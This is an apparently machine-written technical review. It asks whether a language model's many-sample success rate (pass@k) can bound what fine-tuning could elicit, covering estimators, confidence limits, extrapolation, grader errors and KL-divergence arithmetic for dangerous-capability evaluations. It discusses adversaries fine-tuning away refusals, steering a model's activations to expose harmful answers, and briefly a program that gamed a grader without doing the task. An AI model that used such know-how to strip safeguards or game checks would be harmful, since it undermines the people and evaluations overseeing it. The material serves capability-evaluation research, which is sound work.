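# Many-sample success rates as a bound on what fine-tuning can elicit from a language model

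## What the proposed bound says and why evaluators want it

The sampling bound is a proposed rule for estimating how capable a language model could become after further training, using only the model as it is now. An evaluator runs the model on a task many times and counts the successes. According to the rule, a fine-tuned version's chance of success in one attempt will not exceed the original's chance of at least one success in k attempts, for some stated number k.

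AI developers and outside testers test models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems or giving useful help with biological weapons. Someone who wants to misuse a model may also be able to retrain it, so testing only the released version can miss the danger. If the proposed bound were reliable, a long series of failures by the original model would also be evidence about retrained versions.

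### How a model samples answers, and how training changes them

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore draw different tokens early on, and one can end with a right answer and the other with a wrong one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. When the prompt and sampling settings are fixed, each task has a per-sample success probability, p, which is the chance that one sampled attempt succeeds.

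The starting model is the model the adversary begins with. It may be a base model, which has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, or a released model, which the developer has trained further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is additional training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Fine-tuning methods get their information about right answers from different sources, and much of the argument about the bound depends on which source is used. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example solutions, which somebody has to supply and which can contain things the model could not have produced. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so the information comes from that teacher.

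Outcome-reward reinforcement learning provides tasks and a checker but no example solutions. The model samples its own attempts, the checker rewards only those with a correct final result, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If no attempt in the whole run succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce, which is the main intuition behind the sampling bound.

A method's name can mislead on this point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's technical report on a language model for mathematics, sorts training methods by data source. One of them is rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own attempts after a filter removes the wrong ones. This is supervised in form, but like reinforcement learning it trains on the model's own output.

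In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguished an evaluator who has demonstrations of good answers from one who can only judge answers. They studied elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, by hiding skills in models and then trying to recover them. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough. Reinforcement learning from judgements alone also often worked, but they warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable where good demonstrations are missing.

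### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. For a single task it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so pass@100 is about 63%. For a benchmark, researchers usually report the average over its tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage, meaning how much the model can solve at all with repeated attempts.

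A model's success rate can be much higher with many samples than with one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 hand-written problems, using automatic tests to check each program. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. These averages cover problems of very different difficulty. On three example problems in the paper, the per-sample success probability was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even at 0.005, the chance that at least one of a hundred samples succeeds (pass@100) is about 39%.

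Drawing exactly k samples and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate, and putting the observed success rate into the formula above gives a biased one. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is the share of all possible batches of k from those n samples that contain at least one correct answer.

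Pass@k also depends on sampling settings such as temperature. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample but 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied samples make it more likely that at least one is correct. An evaluator who samples only at the finished product's settings may therefore underestimate pass@k and set the bound on what fine-tuning can elicit too low.

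### Three versions of the bound

Write q for the fine-tuned model's success rate in a single attempt at a task. People can mean at least three things by the sampling bound:

1. The single-task version: on a given task, q is no higher than the starting model's pass@k on that same task.

2. The benchmark version: the average of q over a set of tasks is no higher than the starting model's average pass@k over the set.

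3. The budget version: no adversary with a stated training budget (so much computing power, so many sampled attempts, such and such data) can produce a model whose q on the task exceeds the starting model's pass@k, for a k chosen to suit that budget.

All of them need a stated k, because if p is above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, and a ceiling of 100% rules nothing out. When p is very small, pass@k is roughly k times p, so the single-task version with k = 1,000 implies that training cannot multiply a very small success rate by more than about 1,000. If the starting model solves a task once in a million attempts, its success rate after fine-tuning would then be at most 0.1%. Whether training stays within any such limit is an empirical question that the definition of pass@k doesn't settle.

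The benchmark version is weaker than the single-task version. Suppose the starting model solves 60 of 100 tasks within k samples and never solves the other 40. After fine-tuning, it solves 50 tasks every time, including five of those 40. The benchmark version holds, because 50 is less than 60, but the single-task version fails on those five tasks. Research on reasoning mostly reports averages, but an evaluator worried about one dangerous task needs the single-task version.

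The budget version is the one that directly concerns adversaries, since it covers every model they could produce and not just one that a researcher happened to train. It is also the hardest to state well. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, shows what a budget might look like. It defined one danger level by what a model could do either immediately or with post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost. But money is a poor measure of information. A handful of expert demonstrations may cost very little and still give the model information that a million of its own attempts would not, so a budget for this purpose has to specify what data the adversary has.

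Every version of the bound compares the starting model's pass@k with the tuned model's *single-attempt* success rate. This is easy to forget because research papers tend to compare pass@k curves from before and after training. Suppose training raises the success rate on a task from 1% to 5%. Pass@100 then rises from 63% to over 99%, and the tuned model's curve is higher at every k, so by the usual test training has made the model more capable. Yet the sampling bound at k = 100 still holds by a wide margin, because the tuned model's single-attempt rate is 5% and the starting model's pass@100 is 63%.

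If the starting model has the higher pass@k at some k, the bound holds at that k, because the tuned model's single-attempt rate can never exceed its own pass@k. A crossing between the two curves is therefore enough to show that the bound holds at some k, but the bound can also hold when the curves never cross.

### Who would do the fine-tuning

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave the main cases in its guidelines on elicitation: the developer may publish the model's weights, someone may steal them, or the developer's employees may modify the model. In its policy, Anthropic also considered customers of a fine-tuning service, who send training data to the developer and use the resulting model without holding its weights.

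Someone who holds the weights can train them unmonitored with any data and any method, and in two years can use a technique that did not exist when the evaluator tested the model. A fine-tuning customer, by contrast, works on the developer's machines. Anthropic's policy called for filtering customers' training data for harmful content and running automated checks on the tuned models. A developer can also change or close such a service when better training methods appear, but it cannot recall published weights.

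Either kind of adversary may begin by training away refusals. METR classifies ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, which a small amount of fine-tuning will probably remove. If a released model declines a request a thousand times out of a thousand, the measured p is zero because of refusal training and provides almost no evidence about the model's skill. A sampling bound computed from that zero would fail after very little fine-tuning. The measurement therefore only makes sense on a version of the model that does not refuse.

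### Why evaluators would like it to be true

Without such a rule, the evaluator has to play the adversary. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this approach "human-bounding elicitation". A red team, a group of testers playing attackers, fine-tunes and prompts the model, and the evaluator treats the team's results as an upper limit on what real attackers could do. The argument is fairly simple if the red team has more people and more skill than, say, the likely pool of lone terrorists. It fails for published weights over a longer period, because no red team can match the whole research community and its future discoveries.

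*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further, arguing that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all, because later training or new ways of using a model may elicit capabilities the evaluator missed. Its example is Project Naptime, which built new scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and manages its steps). With this scaffolding, a model that earlier testers had under-elicited exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities in a cybersecurity evaluation on the first attempt.

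The sampling bound would fill this gap. If it limited every training procedure, nobody would have to try them all, and the limit would extend to procedures that nobody has invented. METR had a related aim: to estimate what moderate effort could reach without actually doing all the elicitation in advance. (Naptime is a warning here as well. It changed the scaffolding and left the weights alone. The success probability p belongs to a model together with its prompt and tools, and an adversary can improve those too.)

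Sampling is also easier than training because it needs only the model, the task and a way to check answers. Evaluators don't have to collect a training set or wonder whether a disappointing result reflects the model or a badly chosen learning rate. Some developers already publish success rates over multiple samples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of what AI companies disclose, includes pass@12 scores on hacking exercises, but in at least one case it reports no mention of fine-tuning for the domain or task being tested.

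Sampling saves less than it seems to when successes are rare or tasks are long. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) points out that sampling at the scale of real-world use can be prohibitively expensive. Anthropic's first policy allowed roughly $1,000 of computation per attempt at its autonomy tasks. A thousand attempts at one task that each used the full allowance would cost about a million dollars, and fine-tuning might well be cheaper.

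There is also some reason to doubt that the bound covers untried methods. The intuition behind it, that a run with no successes has nothing to reinforce, applies to reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. It gives no reason to expect a limit on training with solutions the model did not produce.

### Where the idea came from

Pass@k was first used to score programs. Chen and colleagues credit Kulal and colleagues with using it in 2019, and introduced the estimator above in their own paper. Anthropic applied a related idea to safety testing in its 2023 policy. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it expected that developers could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher. This approach infers possible reliability from rare success. The sampling bound instead infers a limit from a lack of success, which can be unsound even when the first inference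 is sound. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that nobody could yet truly put an upper bound on the capabilities of such models. It has since revised the policy.

In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported an early result that favoured a limit. Reinforcement learning improved its model's accuracy under majority voting, where the most frequent of k sampled answers is taken as final, but did not improve pass@k. The right answer was already appearing among the samples, and training made it appear more often. The paper suggested that its choice of questions and simple sampling method might partly explain this result.

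The argument became a general dispute in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the starting model's pass@256 as a stand-in for the most that reinforcement learning could achieve in one attempt. A month later, *AceReason-Nemotron* reported that reinforcement learning had raised pass@k on a coding benchmark at values of k from 8 to 64. As of October 2026, whether such training teaches new abilities "remains debated", according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning*.

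## Estimating rare successes from a limited number of samples

Everyone in this dispute, and every evaluator who wants to use the bound, has to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. This is easy when a model often succeeds at a task but much harder when it almost never does, which is the case that matters most for the bound.

### From n samples to pass@k

For n samples with c correct, Chen and colleagues' estimator of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). There are C(n, k) possible batches of k samples, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong answers, so the fraction is the share of batches with no correct answer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator in the same way.

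The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Each batch consists of k independent attempts, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the batches reduces the noise without changing the expected value.

For example, if 2 of 10 samples are correct and k = 3, then 56 of the 120 possible batches contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 49%. This shortcut is too low on average, which is the wrong direction of error when setting a ceiling. The bias arises because underestimating p raises the computed chance of total failure by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

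The estimator works only for k up to n, and it is very noisy near that limit. When k = n, the estimate can only be 0 or 1. If p is 1 in 1,000, the true pass@1000 is 63%, but an evaluator who draws exactly 1,000 samples will report 100% about 63% of the time and 0% otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k in each of their plots, so at that k every question counts as either solved or unsolved. Averaging over a benchmark's questions reduces this noise, but an evaluator testing a single dangerous task cannot do that.

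### Why a benchmark average is not enough

The bound can hold for a benchmark's average while failing on an individual task. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and the starting model succeeds at task A in 20% of attempts and at task B in 1 of 100,000. Its pass@1000 is almost 100% on A and about 1% on B, so the average is about 50.5%. If a fine-tuned version succeeds in half of its attempts at each task, its average is 50%, which is within the bound, but its success rate on B is about 50 times the starting model's pass@1000 on that task.

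Real benchmarks can look like this too. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, released data with 10,000 attempts per problem. Singh and Singh (2026) reanalysed some of it in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. On 127 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had an average pass@1000 of 99.8%. The whole shortfall from 100% came from one question, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved each of the other 126 questions more than 20% of the time.

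*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that average pass@k depends mainly on hard tasks when k is large. A model with a higher average pass@1 than another can therefore have a lower average pass@k.

### What a run of failures proves

If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n samples fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.29%. The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n.

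A task that is never solved in 1,024 samples probably has a success rate below about 1 in 340, or 0.29%. Strictly, the 95% confidence level means only that if the true rate were above 0.29%, all 1,024 samples would fail less than 5% of the time. If a model had a success rate of exactly 0.29% on each of 100 tasks, about five of them would still show no success at all.

When none of the n samples succeeds, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to n. But a per-sample success rate of 0.29% is still compatible with the data, and at that rate the model's pass@1000 would be about 95%.

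| Failures in a row, no success | 95% upper limit on p | Resulting limit on pass@100 | Resulting limit on pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1,024 | 1 in 340 | 25% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

To show with 95% confidence that pass@k is below 5%, an evaluator needs roughly 58 times k attempts with no successes. For k = 1,000, that is about 58,000 attempts at one task. A success rate of 1 in 340 isn't especially low for an adversary, since a training run that makes thousands of attempts at the task would probably produce several successes.

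Even with 10,000 samples per problem, an estimate of pass@1000 can depend on how we treat problems with no successes. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of 140 problems in 10,000 attempts each. Singh and Singh calculated an average pass@1000 of 28.7% by assuming the model had no chance of solving those 87. Adding half a success to each problem's count, a common statistical correction, raised the average to 32.2%. We can't tell from the samples alone which estimate is closer to the true value.

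### Extrapolating to more attempts

Measuring pass@k directly at large k takes so many samples that researchers have tried to predict it from fewer. An older approach plots pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this often predicted pass rates above 100%. The plotted points are also not independent, because they all come from the same samples, and the plot may only become straight at values of k larger than anyone has sampled.

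Their own method models how difficulty varies between tasks. It assumes that the per-task success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The number of successes on each task then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the method picks the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The forecast is

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

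where B is the beta function, a standard integral. If α = β = 1, for instance, every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1). The method also spends its samples unevenly. Each new attempt goes to a task with the fewest successes so far, because telling a 25% task from a 75% task says almost nothing about pass@1000.

Kazdan and colleagues tested this on recorded data with 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and attempts to get harmful answers. They gave the method a small part of the data, on the order of one to a hundred samples per problem, and predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000. It came closer to the truth than the older methods, with a mean squared error more than ten times lower for some models. (In one of their synthetic tests the advantage was far larger, but there they drew the success probabilities from a uniform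 distribution, which is itself a beta distribution.)

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption about the tail. Under a beta distribution, the share of tasks with a success probability below some small x is proportional to x^α, and the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). With α = 0.5, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 cuts the unsolved share by a factor of ten. Under this distribution no task is strictly impossible, so the forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. When Kazdan and colleagues made half of a synthetic benchmark impossible and spread the samples evenly, the forecasts were too high. They also could not check success rates below 1 in 10,000, and they note that AI companies need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude larger than theirs.

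Singh and Singh proved a more basic limit. With n samples per task, the counts of successes generally determine average pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks the benchmark has. For example, tasks with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 will both almost always show zero successes in 16 attempts, so telling them apart requires an assumption, even though their pass@1000 values are 63% and 10%.

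For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, the results from 16 samples per problem were compatible with anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved at k = 1,000. The full 10,000 samples gave a value of 3.1%. With 64 samples per problem, the range narrowed to 3.08% to 3.19%, so a moderate increase in sampling can make the estimate much more precise.

The beta-binomial forecast, fitted to 64 samples per problem, had mixed results when checked against better estimates. On MATH it predicted that 4.3% of problems would remain unsolved, when the better estimate was 3.0%, a modest error that makes the ceiling slightly too low. On GSM8K it predicted 0.001%, when the better estimate was 0.2%. There, 126 questions were easy for the model and one was very hard, and a smooth curve fitted to the easy ones left almost no probability for the hard one.

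All these forecasts are for an average over tasks, but an evaluator concerned with one dangerous task needs an estimate for that task. Under the fitted distribution, the expected p after n failures and no successes is α / (α + β + n). But this estimate treats the dangerous task as a random draw from the same population as the others, which is hard to justify if the evaluator chose it because it was unusual.

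### Extrapolating to more prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated over prompts rather than attempts. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. They aimed to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of prompts from a few hundred.

One method converts each prompt's success probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, log S(ψ) is approximately aψ + b among the highest scores. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The estimated score that only one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b) / a, which can be converted back into a probability.

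Jones and colleagues' main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler log-normal fit. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

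Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence. The researchers could calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities, so they could measure tiny probabilities without sampling until the sentence appeared. But a task usually has many acceptable answers, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the probability that the model gives any acceptable answer.

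This method can show an evaluator that the p measured with one prompt may be far below the p that an attacker would get with the best of 100,000, but it doesn't estimate pass@k for a fixed prompt. It assumes that the straight line continues well beyond the data and that the evaluation set already includes the kinds of prompt that work best. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who do not adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

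### Successes that are not real

A measured p can be wrong for reasons that more sampling won't fix. An evaluator who relies on the bound may underestimate what fine-tuning can elicit if the estimate of pass@k is too low. For a researcher testing the bound, the concern is an inflated pass@k for the starting model, which can make the bound seem to hold when it doesn't.

Lucky guesses inflate many-sample success rates. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random gives about a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 tries. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 samples partly for this reason.

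Yue and colleagues' argument depends on base models solving hard questions at large k, so they checked by hand whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, they examined the 25 questions that the base model got right at least once but in fewer than 5% of samples. For 24 of them, at least one sample had both valid reasoning and the right answer.

For the 30 AIME questions from 2024, the researchers also asked the model to answer without any reasoning and dropped the questions it occasionally got right that way, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of samples each. The researchers set aside one ambiguous case and found a valid solution for five of the other six.

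These checks make it unlikely that luck explains most of the rare successes, though six AIME questions is a small sample. They are less useful for estimating p. If 10 of 1,024 answers are right but only one of those 10 has valid reasoning, the relevant success rate is a tenth of the measured one.

Hand-checking every answer is slow, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same estimator, but c counts only the correct answers whose reasoning a second language model approves. An audit, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), inserted errors into the reasoning and found that the judge models' approval rates barely changed. The judges mostly responded to whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. So far, this type of automatic check is therefore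 a poor substitute for checking by hand.

Programming looks safer because, as Yue and colleagues argue, a program that passes every test is rarely a lucky guess. But tests can be incomplete, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that wrong programs pass unit tests more often on harder problems, where the model needs many attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the related finding that a model's accuracy is correlated with its rate of false passes on three programming benchmarks.

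At large k, even a grader that rarely makes mistakes can greatly inflate pass@k. If a model cannot do a task at all but the grader wrongly passes 1 answer in 1,000, the measured pass@1000 will be 63%. Measuring a success rate much below the grader's false-pass rate requires checking the passes some other way.

### Settings that hide a skill

Underestimating a success rate is more dangerous for a safety evaluator than overestimating it. Refusals, for example, can make a common behaviour look very rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% produced at least one.

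Angell and colleagues also showed how to measure such rates with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make refusals less likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original. With this method, called importance sampling, they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The technique seems harder to apply to a skill the model lacks, because the evaluator needs an altered model that succeeds much more often. Fine-tuning might produce one, but the bound was supposed to make that training unnecessary.

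The wording of a request also affects p. In the same study, harmless-looking rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Singh and Singh stress that changing the token limit or the software that extracts and scores answers also changes p.

Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, after finding that base models got worse above 1.0. They gave base models no worked examples in the prompt, to keep the comparison with trained models fair, although base models without examples often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers. That choice is sensible for research, but a safety evaluator wants the highest p that prompting can reach and should include examples.

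They also cut off most answers at 16,384 tokens. If every correct solution to a task takes 20,000 tokens, p is zero under that limit, and even a million samples would not reveal the skill. p is also zero if the task needs a tool the evaluator did not provide.

Graders can also hide a model's skills by rejecting correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of AI agents rebuilding old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and two allowed incorrect work to pass. One of those two gave full marks on a fluid-simulation task to a 134-line program that evaluated formulas printed in the task description instead of simulating anything.

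### Why dangerous tasks are hard to grade

A mathematics benchmark can be scored by comparing two numbers. Some hacking exercises are nearly as easy to score, because the model has to retrieve a hidden string. But a program has no answer key for checking instructions for making a biological weapon. Testing them directly would mean following them, which is dangerous and generally illegal. An expert who only reads them may miss an error that would ruin the result.

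Researchers therefore use stand-ins. To count useful instructions among sampled answers, Jones and colleagues checked whether a particular keyword appeared in the text. This check accepts wrong recipes that contain the keyword and rejects correct ones that use another term. Keyword matching may be good enough for testing a forecasting method, but it is a weak basis for a claim about success rates of 1 in 10,000.

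Expert grading is more trustworthy but much slower. At ten minutes per answer, grading 1,024 answers to one task takes about 170 hours, and grading the 58,000 needed to bound pass@1000 below 5% would take nearly 10,000 hours. An evaluator can save most of that time by using an automatic filter to discard obvious failures and sending only the rest to experts. The filter must very rarely discard real successes, but when successes are this rare, there may be none to test it on.

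## Mathematical results on what training can reach

An evaluator who knew a model's per-sample success probability exactly would still have to work out how far training could raise it. Simple probability theory shows how much a model must change for its success rate to rise from p to q. Theorems about simplified models show how many attempts certain training methods need to make that change.

### Why unlimited sampling gives no bound

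At each position in a text, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text within the length limit has a positive probability too. If a task has a correct written answer within that limit, p is above zero, which is why the sampling bound needs a stated k.

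A model that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given 1,000-token answer about once in 10^5000 attempts, but its pass@k would still approach 100% as k grew without limit.

Some sampling settings do make the probability of a correct answer exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only a fixed number of the likeliest tokens at each position, and top-p sampling keeps only the likeliest tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. If every correct answer needs a discarded token, no number of samples will produce a correct answer. An adversary can turn these settings off, so an evaluator learns little about the model from such a zero.

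### How far the model has to move

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a tuned model T and a starting model S on one prompt, it is

D = Σ_y T(y) ln(T(y) / S(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two models are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study the same quantity, averaged over prompts, as a penalty that many training methods use to keep a model close to where it started.

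To find the least a model has to move, sort all the answers into two groups, correct and incorrect. The starting model gives them probabilities p and 1 − p, and the tuned model gives them q and 1 − q. Merging answers into groups can never increase the KL divergence, so

D ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The two sides are equal when training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by q/p and that of every incorrect answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is pure sharpening, since the correct answers keep their proportions relative to each other.

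For p = 0.001 and q = 0.9, the first term is 0.9 × ln 900, or 6.12, and the second is −0.23, so the model has to move at least 5.9 nats. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 12.1 nats. Each tenfold decrease in p adds only about 2.1 nats, because the minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/p.

Training can be compared with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The user draws n attempts and keeps a correct one if there is one. The probability that this procedure outputs a particular answer is at most n times the answer's probability in a single sample, so the procedure's KL divergence from the starting model is at most ln n. The standard bound is slightly tighter, ln n − (n − 1)/n.

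With a checker to pick out a correct answer, raising the success rate from p = 0.001 to 90% takes 2,302 attempts. The standard bound on the resulting divergence from the starting model is 6.7 nats. The actual divergence is 5.9 nats, the lowest possible for a 90% success rate, because a right-or-wrong check doesn't change the relative probabilities among correct answers or among incorrect ones. A model fine-tuned to succeed in 90% of single attempts can therefore be as close to the starting model as this sampling procedure is.

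These results would bound what an adversary could achieve with a limited KL divergence, though perhaps not tightly. If the limit were 3 nats and p were 1 in a million, the formula would allow a success rate of about 26%. Repeated sampling would need about 300,000 attempts to match that rate.

In practice, nothing limits the KL divergence of an adversary who holds the weights, because they can choose whether to apply a penalty. Huang and colleagues cite several published training recipes that omit it. A developer running a fine-tuning service could limit the KL divergence of its customers' models, but a limit on the average over prompts would be weak, because a change of 12 nats on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.012 nats to the average.

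A KL divergence also can't be converted directly into an amount of money or computing time. Supervised fine-tuning on a single correct solution might move a model 12 nats on that prompt with little of either. The rarity of correct solutions matters much more for a method that has to find one by sampling.

### How many successes a training run finds

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of outcome-reward reinforcement learning, samples a group of attempts at each prompt and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues point out in *TailSFT* (2026) that a prompt contributes nothing to the update if every attempt in its group fails.

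An illustrative run of 200 training steps, each with 512 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt, makes 200 × 512 × 16 = 1,638,400 attempts. An evaluator who has seen 1,024 failures in a row on one task can't rule out a success rate of 0.29%, the 95% upper limit. If the run trains on similar tasks and the success rate is 0.29% on each of them, it will produce about 4,750 successes.

At p = 0.29%, about 4.5% of groups contain a success, so around 23 of the 512 prompts in the first step give the model something to learn from. That number grows in later steps as training raises p.

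At a lower success rate of p = 1 in 100,000, the same run would produce 16 successes on average. At 1 in a million it would produce 1.6, and at 1 in 100 million it would most likely produce none. The exploration budget therefore roughly limits how rare a success this kind of training can use, and for this run the limit is around 1 in a million.

That suggests an uncomfortably large k for the budget version of the sampling bound. If the adversary can make 1.6 million attempts, k should be about 1.6 million rather than 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that pass@k is below 5% at that k would take roughly 95 million consecutive failures.

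The comparison depends on the training tasks being similar to the dangerous one. If the run cycled through 10,000 prompts, each would receive only about 164 attempts, far fewer than the evaluator's 1,024. The run's advantage would then come entirely from transfer, in which success on some prompts improves the model on others. Malladi and colleagues mention transfer from easier to harder prompts as one way training can get past a low initial success rate. The arithmetic above does not include this transfer, so an adversary with a good set of easier tasks might start from a p well below one in a million.

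### The coverage principle

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study what a model must get from pretraining for later sampling and training to work. They compare the model with a reference distribution of answers, such as an expert's. Their coverage profile at scale N is the probability that an answer drawn from the reference is at least N times as likely under the reference as under the model, so lower values are better.

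Suppose an expert gives a certain answer half the time and the model gives it once in 1,000 attempts. The ratio is 500, so the answer counts as missed at N = 100 but covered at N = 1,000.

They prove that a good coverage profile is sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed and, in the worst case, necessary. Malladi and colleagues give an explicit bound for sufficiency. If the coverage profile at scale N is at most one half, then with 2N ln(1/ε) samples the expected reward falls short of the reference's by at most the coverage profile plus ε. For ε = 1%, that is about 9N samples.

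This theorem is about sampling with a checker, so it does not prove the sampling bound. Chen, Huang and colleagues are much more cautious about reinforcement learning, writing that its dependence on coverage is "less well understood" and that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

Most of their paper concerns how pretraining produces coverage. They assume that some model in the class being trained exactly matches the training data's distribution. Under that assumption, coverage can improve faster than the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pretraining progress, would suggest. The training data must also contain the skill. If the data distribution gives a correct answer 10% of the time, and the model covers all but a share ε of that distribution at scale N/10, the error on the task is about 10ε.

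A low loss does not guarantee good coverage. In one of their experiments, a small transformer learned to find paths through graphs from two kinds of problem, mixed 90 to 10. The loss fell throughout training, but coverage got worse in the second half because the model improved on the common kind at the expense of the rare one. An evaluator therefore can't infer pass@k at large k from the training loss.

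Malladi and colleagues tested whether better coverage helps later reinforcement learning. Their method, TailSFT, is supervised fine-tuning that skips the examples on which the model has already improved most. It raised the pass@16 of the open model OLMo-3 7B by up to 17 percentage points over ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On the programming benchmark MBPP+, pass@1 fell by 1.7 points while pass@16 rose by 4.1.

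After the same GRPO training, models that started from the TailSFT versions scored up to 4 points higher in a single attempt. This is decent evidence that many-sample success predicts the result of reinforcement learning better than single-sample success does. However, the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and small values of k, and the experiment compared starting points but did not test for a ceiling.

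### The cost of a hidden answer

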